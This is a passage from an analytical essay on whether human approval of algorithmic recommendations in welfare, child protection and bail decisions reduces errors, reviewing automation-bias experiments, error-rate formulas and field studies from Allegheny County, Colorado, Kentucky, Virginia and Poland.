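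Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes keeping human overseers but planning for their failure. Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, such as a bonus for clearing the queue. Democracies build distrust of fallible office-holders into their institutions through elections, limited terms and courts, and Laux applies the same approach to the people who oversee AI. His six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a welfare office, this might mean that overseers give reasons, serve for a fixed period, decide difficult cases in a group and have narrowly defined powers, while courts can review their work and outsiders can see it.

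Laux also distinguishes constitutive oversight, where there is no decision until a person acts, from corrective oversight, where a person corrects a decision. Human approval is constitutive, so no decision is made while the official is away. This protects a claimant from a refusal but also leaves her waiting for a payment.

### The claimant's power to object

Both proposals focus on the agency and its staff, so Ji's complaint about research on human oversight applies to them too. Even if a caseworker judges well, the claimant may have no way to question how the agency has described her. The system may already have represented her need as a predicted cost before anyone reviews her case.

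Ji also criticises research on recourse, which studies how to tell a refused person what she would have to change to get a different answer. That research takes a goal such as qualifying for a programme as given, but the person might want to dispute whether the programme measures the right thing. Ji adds a duty of "counterfactual reparation", which requires an institution to acknowledge and repair the alternatives a person lost when an automated pathway failed her. Back payments alone would probably not be enough for a tenant evicted after a wrongful benefit cut.

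This argument is philosophical and chiefly about life-shaping choices such as careers. It offers no evidence that a power to object protects claimants better than an official's approval does. As Ji partly recognises, disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and less knowledge of how institutions work, so a safeguard that depends on their objecting will be weakest for many who need it most. An objection is also useless unless it reaches an official with the power to change the decision, so contestation still depends on officials, although it changes when they become involved and which claimants get their attention.

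### Three replies

Testing a whole system is a good way to find patterns and a poor way to find the odd case. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000 and an agency tests its software on 1,000 claims drawn at random. The chance that the test includes no affected claim is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so nine times out of ten the agency would see nothing wrong. In a scheme with two million claimants, the fault would harm about 200 people. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example, a risk calculator that assumes patients can have blood transfusions. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct for this. The reply is sound, but it supports approval only if the official has the unusual fact and the time to think about it. Green can also accept an official for such cases, provided that the agency tests whether officials recognise them.

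A more worrying reply is that agencies may not do institutional oversight properly. They would write their own justifications, and a long impact assessment can replace real scrutiny just as a signature can. Public review may not help unpopular groups either. Elected politicians approved New Zealand's automated benefit suspensions, and voters may be happy with a system that is harsh on migrants or people on benefits. An official who looks at the individual offers some protection against an indifferent majority, but she works for the same government and has to apply its rules.

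Finally, approval might make decisions more legitimate even if it adds little accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them. But it mattered far more to people whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. Seeming legitimate is also different from being legitimate. If an official's signature makes claimants accept wrong refusals that they would otherwise have appealed, it has the effect Green criticizes. This defense of approval works only if the official gives real reasons and can act on the claimant's response.

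### What would count as evidence

A high override rate does not show that approval works, because officials may be overriding the wrong recommendations. The useful test compares the errors they remove with the errors they add. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officials correct, and w the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject, approval reduces the number of errors only when

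p × c > (1 − p) × w.

Take 10,000 recommendations, with invented rates. If 5 per cent are wrong and officials correct 40 per cent of those, they remove 200 errors. If they also reject 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they add 285, and the total rises from 500 to 585. With worse software, wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same officials would remove 800 errors and add 240. They are most useful when the software is so poor that the agency perhaps should not be using it. (Counting errors equally is a simplification. If most of the officials' mistakes favour claimants, a government might reasonably accept more of them.)

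Green's argument would be much weaker if ordinary officials with ordinary caseloads passed this test in field trials, or if evidence showed that they regularly correct mistakes in the rare cases that audits miss. Supporters of approval should be troubled if officials override the software about as often when it is right as when it is wrong, or if claimants understand a refusal no better when an official has signed it.

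Institutional oversight needs its own test. Researchers could count how often the reviewing body rejects a system or makes the agency change it, and check whether the systems it approves cause fewer wrongful decisions than systems that were never reviewed. If the body approves nearly everything and the error rates are the same, its approval is a rubber stamp too.

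## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Green's argument against human approval depends on the testable claim that officials seldom catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits, and they distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, which is the automation bias described earlier, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Psychologists often use "automation bias" for both.

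A caseworker makes an error of commission if she approves a suspension for missing evidence when the evidence is in the file. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look for an underpayment because the software overlooked it. Human approval mainly guards against errors of commission, since an official who sees only the recommended suspensions never opens the files that the software passed over.

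### Students and pilots in the simulator

*Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on this research for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. The flights included 100 events that required the student to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

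The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

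Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these error rates as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. It did not mention that students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events for which the aid was right, students with it averaged 83 correct responses and students without it averaged 72. By subtraction, students with the aid got fewer than six of the other 12 events right, while students without it got almost all of them right. The aid therefore gained students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. If both effects had stayed the same size per event, an aid that was wrong about a fifth of the time would have given no overall benefit, although people would probably be more careful with an aid that failed so often.

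In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. This is discouraging for an agency that plans to add a second reviewer, but the pairs shared one screen, and the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. The experiment didn't test separate checks by two people, which the AI Act requires for biometric matches.

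Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In one simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, a related study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. An agency therefore can't rely on officials' own accounts to find out whether they check recommendations.

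### Why people miss the mistake

Skitka suggested several explanations to Aviation Today. People prefer the option that takes the least mental effort. When they share a task, they also work less hard and feel less responsible for the result, as members of a group often do. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

Her data fit the explanation about responsibility. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. But it's unclear whether these beliefs caused the errors. Students who never looked at the gauges would have had little chance of noticing that the instructions were wrong, so their trust in the aid may have been a result of their errors.

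In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that people monitor automation poorly when they have several things to do at once, because the other tasks compete for their attention. On this account, a conscientious person who doesn't especially trust the system can still miss its mistakes. The review found automation bias in both beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals.

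Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Such measures may still reduce it. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they made just as many errors of omission.

The evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-welfare workers, cites other research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Putting an official's name on a decision may therefore make her more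 careful only if she expects someone to ask her about it.

Errors could be more or less likely in a benefits office than in a cockpit. A caseworker usually has minutes instead of seconds to decide, and she doesn't have to steer while she reads. But her evidence may be incomplete or contradictory, whereas the gauges in the simulator were always right. She may also never learn that a decision was wrong.

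### Experiments with public decisions

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands (*Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

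The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904. In both, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. But these experiments compared two sources of advice, whereas Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. If participants follow bad advice from an expert and an algorithm equally often, they show no special weakness for algorithms but still let mistakes through, such as a wrong prediction that leads to a teacher losing her job.

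The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it did not matter whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Even if an agency's software makes the same number of mistakes about two groups, officials could therefore correct more of the mistakes about one of them.

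In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but they did not find selective adherence either. They thought the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, which had just become a national scandal, might have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the scandal was the reason, their alertness might fade.

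For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited 554 people online, gave them short profiles of real defendants and asked them to predict whether each would fail to return to court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw the software's risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but still did worse than the software alone. They could not reliably judge how accurate the software or their own predictions were. The score also pushed their estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones.

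A score may also change officials' decisions even when they understand it correctly. In a later laboratory experiment, Green and Chen found that risk assessments can change how people weigh risk against other considerations, as summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). For example, a judge's predictions could improve while her decisions got worse, if she gave too little weight to a defendant's liberty because the only number in front of her measured risk.

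*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested something closer to an approval step. In an online experiment with 292 participants, some had to accept a prediction as it stood and others could adjust it. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its predictions. But they were less likely to intervene when a prediction was among the least accurate, so their changes made the results worse on average. Choosing at random which predictions to adjust would have reached more of the least accurate ones. The experiment also supports part of Green's claim about adoption, since the promise of human control made the algorithm more acceptable without making it more accurate. However, the participants were not officials, and their task was artificial.

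In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems' recommendations equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some influence. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

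This is strong evidence against relying on human approval to stop discrimination, because the participants did similar work in real life. It is weaker evidence about other mistakes, which may be easier to see in a single case. A recommendation to hire one man instead of one woman may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many decisions. An auditor with a thousand files could detect it, but an official who sees one file at a time may have no way to.

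### Cadets, civilians and the 45 per cent

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

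On the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 per cent) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in 45.1 per cent of trials for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. Given their denominators, these rates don't show that rejecting good advice is a much bigger problem than following bad advice.

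The 1,592 and 516 trials appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, which gives roughly 1,580 trials for the public and 520 for the cadets. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, the rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

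The aversion figures are harder to interpret because they seem to include people who had no reason to switch. A trial counts as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer was already right. The cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well on the easier rounds, about 200 of the 229 cases counted as aversion were cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start. The other 30 or so would be about half of the cases in which correct advice contradicted a cadet's first answer. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the 45 per cent figure is a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

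The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more reliable, and it remained after adjustment for knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they learned that the source of advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. However, the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI.

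Neither group did quite the same task as officials who approve recommendations. Participants had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an official usually sees the recommendation first. They also could not make errors of omission, because they could not revise their answer in rounds without advice.

### Experts on familiar tasks

The cadet experiment suggests that it matters who does the checking. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why researchers disagree about automation bias. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found it and four did not. Most of the nine used either online workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly, or experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The few that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that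 found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

This gives supporters of human approval a reasonable reply to many of the laboratory results, since a person paid a small sum to guess whether strangers will re-offend is a poor substitute for a judge. But Ziadeh and Knoche looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and they had only 13 studies, which differed in many other ways. They also note that bias seems more common when people have to predict the future, because the data are incomplete and the task is harder. By that reasoning, people would be more likely to rely on software when judging whether a child will suffer harm next year than when checking whether a claimant has declared all her savings.

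Expertise does not remove the problem, since the pilots who shut down an engine were experts doing a familiar task. One possible reason is that experts learn to trust equipment that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An official might therefore be most likely to miss a mistake after seeing hundreds of correct recommendations in a row, as she would in a well-run office.

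In a field experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university read 19,545 applications, each alongside a software-generated score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose at random which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

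The officers evidently did not defer to the scores. But this does not show whether they could spot a wrong score, because there is no single right answer about whom a university should admit. Officers who ignored the scores completely would have produced the same result. That would have protected applicants from arbitrary scores, but the university would have gained very little by providing the scores. The university also used no score as a threshold, so officers who disagreed with a score did not have to override anything or explain themselves.

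Experts may find a language model's wrong answers harder to reject because the model can write plausible reasons for them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases using output from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the output for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw output without the errors. The trial was small, and because no group worked without ChatGPT, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The result is still a warning for agencies that plan to have a language model draft decisions for caseworkers to approve.

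### People and software together

Most of these experiments tested whether people follow bad advice. A government also needs to know whether a person and software together do better than the software alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments, comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together in each.

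On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed them.

In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and both together 69 per cent. In another, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and both together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at recognising when the software is wrong, while people who are bad at it replace the software's correct answers with their own wrong ones.

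Going by the meta-analysis, giving software to officials who now decide without it will probably help. But if an agency would otherwise let the software decide alone, adding an approval step may well add errors. This second comparison matters for laws that require human approval, and approval does worst in it when the software predicts better than the staff.

These averages combine very different tasks, many of them done by online volunteers, and count all errors equally. A benefits official can phone the claimant, for example, which participants in an experiment usually can't do. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't justify abandoning approval everywhere, but it supports Green's demand that agencies show their officials can do the job.

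### When approval reduces errors

A formula for the error rate after review extends the earlier test of whether officials remove more errors than they add. Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that officials correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Two groups of errors remain after review. The officials miss e(1 − d) of the software's errors and add (1 − e)f of their own, so

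error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, review raised the error rate from 5 to 5.85 per cent. If those officials had overturned only 1 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 3, the rate would have fallen:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95 per cent.

The earlier test also sets an upper limit on f, which has to be smaller than e × d ÷ (1 − e). For officials who correct 40 per cent of errors, the limits are:

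| Software's error rate | Largest share of correct outputs officials can overturn without adding errors overall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 10% |

When software is very accurate, officials can do more harm than good by wrongly overturning one correct output in 200. If reliable automation makes people less watchful, officials may also correct a smaller share of the errors as the software improves, and even fewer wrong reversals would then be enough to outweigh the benefit of their corrections.

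Skitka's first experiment gives enough information to try the formula on real data. The aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, so e was 12 per cent. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 47 per cent of those 12 events and incorrectly, or not at all, to about 5.6 per cent of the other 88. This gives

0.12 × 0.53 + 0.88 × 0.056 ≈ 11.3 per cent.

Students without the aid had an error rate of 16.3 per cent. The aid therefore helped the students a good deal, but the students improved on the aid by less than one percentage point. (They were operating controls and not approving decisions, so the numbers should not be applied directly to caseworkers.)

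Researchers who give participants only wrong advice can estimate how often people reject wrong advice (d) but not how often they reject correct advice (f), so they cannot tell whether review helps overall. Agencies have the same problem if they count only the mistakes that officials caught. They also need to examine a sample of overrides to find out how many were wrong.

The formula still gives every error equal weight, although a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant. In an invented example, software refuses 2,000 applications, 300 of them wrongly, and grants 8,000, 200 of them wrongly. Each wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant. The officials again correct 40 per cent of errors and overturn 3 per cent of correct outputs.

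| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,700 |
| Officials review everything | 414 | 171 | 585 | 2,241 |
| Officials review refusals only | 180 | 251 | 431 | 1,151 |

Reviewing everything makes matters worse, because the officials turn 234 correct grants into refusals. When the same officials review only the refusals, they reduce both the number of errors and the harm. They have fewer correct outputs to spoil, and 15 per cent of the recommendations they see are wrong instead of 5 per cent. If w is the harm of a wrongful refusal divided by that of a wrongful grant, and e, d and f now refer only to the refusals, review reduces harm when

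w × e × d > (1 − e) × f.

In this example w is 5, so the officials could wrongly overturn up to 35 per cent of the correct refusals before review did more harm than good. This result supports DWP's practice of letting only a person refuse a Universal Credit advance. It also means officials who are too lenient do much less damage than those who are too strict, at least where a wrongful grant only costs money.

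In child protection, wrongly closing a case may lead to a child's death, while wrongly investigating a family does serious but usually smaller harm. An agency that gave more weight to wrongful closures would have officials check the cases that software recommends closing. These are usually the most numerous cases and the least likely to be read carefully.

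## How officials use recommendations in practice

An agency can easily count how often its officials override the software, but the count is hard to interpret because a low rate can mean either that the software is accurate or that officials are approving its errors. In a hypothetical example, two benefits offices each override 1 of every 100 recommendations. In one office, the software is wrong once in 100 cases, and the officials catch that error. In the other, it is wrong 20 times in 100, but the officials approve nearly everything because the queue is long.

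Telling the two offices apart requires knowing whether their decisions were right. This is difficult because, as in the New York bail study, researchers often cannot observe what would have happened under a different decision. The best field studies address this by using a randomised trial, a chance event or the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Most of them come from American child protection and courts. The most quoted European figures, from Poland and Spain, measure how often officials override recommendations, but not how the cases turned out.

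### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports about children. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public mental health services. In the first version, a report also received a "mandatory" flag if the predicted risk of foster care was very high. Despite the name, staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

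Until late 2017, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The tool influenced staff. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the children who would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has the capacity to.

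But staff sometimes overrode the tool. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that showed a mandatory flag, and 57 per cent of those flagged because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those the tool had underrated and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underrated and 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the staff's suspicions were sound.

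This is some of the best evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes in real work, but their review only partly protected families. A family with a false mandatory flag was still more likely than not to be investigated, and below the highest scores, staff treated overrated families much like correctly rated ones.

Staff were also well placed to notice these mistakes. They could open the correct records in the county's data system, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the recalculated one. It therefore doesn't measure how often staff notice that a correctly calculated score is misleading about a family, which is the kind of mistake that remains once an agency has fixed its bugs.

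### The racial gap in Allegheny

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the county had let the first version of the tool decide alone, assuming it would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the decisions staff made with the tool.

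The county later told the researchers that their data contained errors, and supplied a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, reran every calculation. These are the corrected rates:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
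| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding survived, but the table shows that staff reduced the gap only in comparison with a simulated policy that the county never adopted. The gap hardly changed from the one in staff decisions before the tool. The simulated policy would also have been more intrusive, with about 59 per cent of these children investigated, while staff investigated about 47 per cent. The higher investigation rate probably does not explain the whole difference in the gap, because in the original data the tool alone had a larger gap than staff at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

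The correction reversed one result. The tool alone had seemed more accurate than staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. The override rate is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode the mandatory flag for 21.0 per cent of flagged children, whereas De-Arteaga's figures imply 34 per cent. The two teams used different periods and exclusions, and De-Arteaga's team used the scores that staff had seen at the time. Since two careful studies of one office can differ this much, readers have some reason to doubt a single override rate in a press release.

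To learn how staff had narrowed the gap, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 of them in July 2021. Most thought the tool overrated families with long records of contact with public services, who are more often Black, and gave too little weight to the new allegation. One caseworker wanted to take no action on a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and didn't need protection at home. Five caseworkers also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. By 2021 the county was using a second version of the tool, so the interviews are only indirect evidence of why staff had disagreed with the first one.

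Rittenhouse (2026) gives the tool itself more credit. She finds that its introduction reduced the racial gaps in both investigations and removals from home, and her results suggest that Black and white children were both better off. The raw rates in the table fell too little to show this clearly, so the size of the effect probably depends on how researchers adjust for changes in which families were reported.

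### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives stronger evidence on outcomes, from a trial in a large Colorado county that covered 4,681 children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households to have a risk score available to staff or not. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and in the treated group they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based on family history, not the new allegation. The teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

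The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which neither the software nor the social workers controlled. Children in the treated group had 21 per cent fewer admissions involving injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which would happen by chance slightly less than 5 times in 100. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar though sometimes weaker results, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

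Teams using the score chose better among families with similar scores. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring families more often. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer hospital visits for harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group, and investigators found more injuries among the children they did visit.

The teams' notes suggest a possible reason. When staff had the score, they wrote more about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Because the score summarised the family's history, staff may have been able to think more about its current situation. Almost all the gains came in complicated cases, such as those where staff recorded uncertainty in their notes. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that staff were ignoring it.

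The law did not allow the software to decide alone, so the researchers simulated a group in which it did. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, the teams did slightly better at preventing harm. But the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the paper's claim that people and software together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result supports. Requiring an investigation for the highest scores would also have made little difference. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was far above average when staff worked without the tool, but close to average when they had it. Staff with the tool had therefore already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

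The results on race are less certain. In the control group, staff were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when staff had the tool. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Racial gaps in harm to children also seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, but it came from a software error.

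The tool showed these teams a score but did not recommend a decision. They decided as a group, using information that the software did not have. The trial is good evidence for that arrangement, but it does not show that one official with a recommendation and an "accept" button would do as well.

### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

The evidence from judges is less encouraging. Kentucky has used some kind of scoring in bail decisions since the 1970s. In 2011 it began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment, hoping to reduce its jail population. Release without a cash payment became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it.

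Judges often departed from the recommendations of risk assessment tools. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody supervised how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring them.

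Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that the reform widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and partly because individual judges overrode them more often when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, told The Intercept that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. This pattern, which sent people to jail, resembles the selective adherence that researchers found in the Dutch survey experiment.

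Kentucky's judges used their discretion in ways that increased racial disparity, while Allegheny's staff made decisions with less disparity than their tool alone would have produced. Both results are plausible. The Allegheny staff were correcting a specific error they believed the tool made, and they often discussed cases with a colleague. Kentucky judges usually set bail alone, often after a short phone call with a pretrial officer.

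### When the judge has another aim

Virginia adopted a risk assessment for sentencing in 2002 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But this brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In *Judging Risk*, the legal scholars Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it.

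Age explains part of the result. Young people are more likely to re-offend, so they get high scores, but judges tended to treat them leniently. Judges have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. These overrides were mistakes by the tool's standard, but they may have been correct by the ordinary standards of sentencing, because a sentence depends partly on what someone deserves. Any study that scores officials against a prediction can likewise count a justified decision as a mistake.

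*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with a real judge. The judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the defendant's scores and a recommendation about release in randomly chosen cases, and decided the others without them. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

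### The judges who beat the algorithm

Average results can hide large differences between officials. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured these differences among bail judges. It compared each judge's record with an estimate of how many released defendants would have committed misconduct, such as missing court, if the judge had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of people. The decisions came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

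When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking details.

A law that requires an official's approval usually gives every official the same power to override. If this city is typical, most officials do harm when they use that power, and only a few do good. An agency could send doubtful cases to the officials with the best records, but it would first have to track each official's overrides and what followed. The result comes from one city and one kind of prediction, and a judge may have had reasons for an override that the misconduct rate does not capture. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the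 judges were experienced and the cases were real.

### Poland's 0.58 per cent

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned a profile that the clerk could change. Clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, a figure that critics of human oversight often cite.

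The number entered the international literature through a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, which took it from official labour ministry data. It therefore covers only the early part of a scheme that ran until 2019. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors and their belief that the computer was objective.

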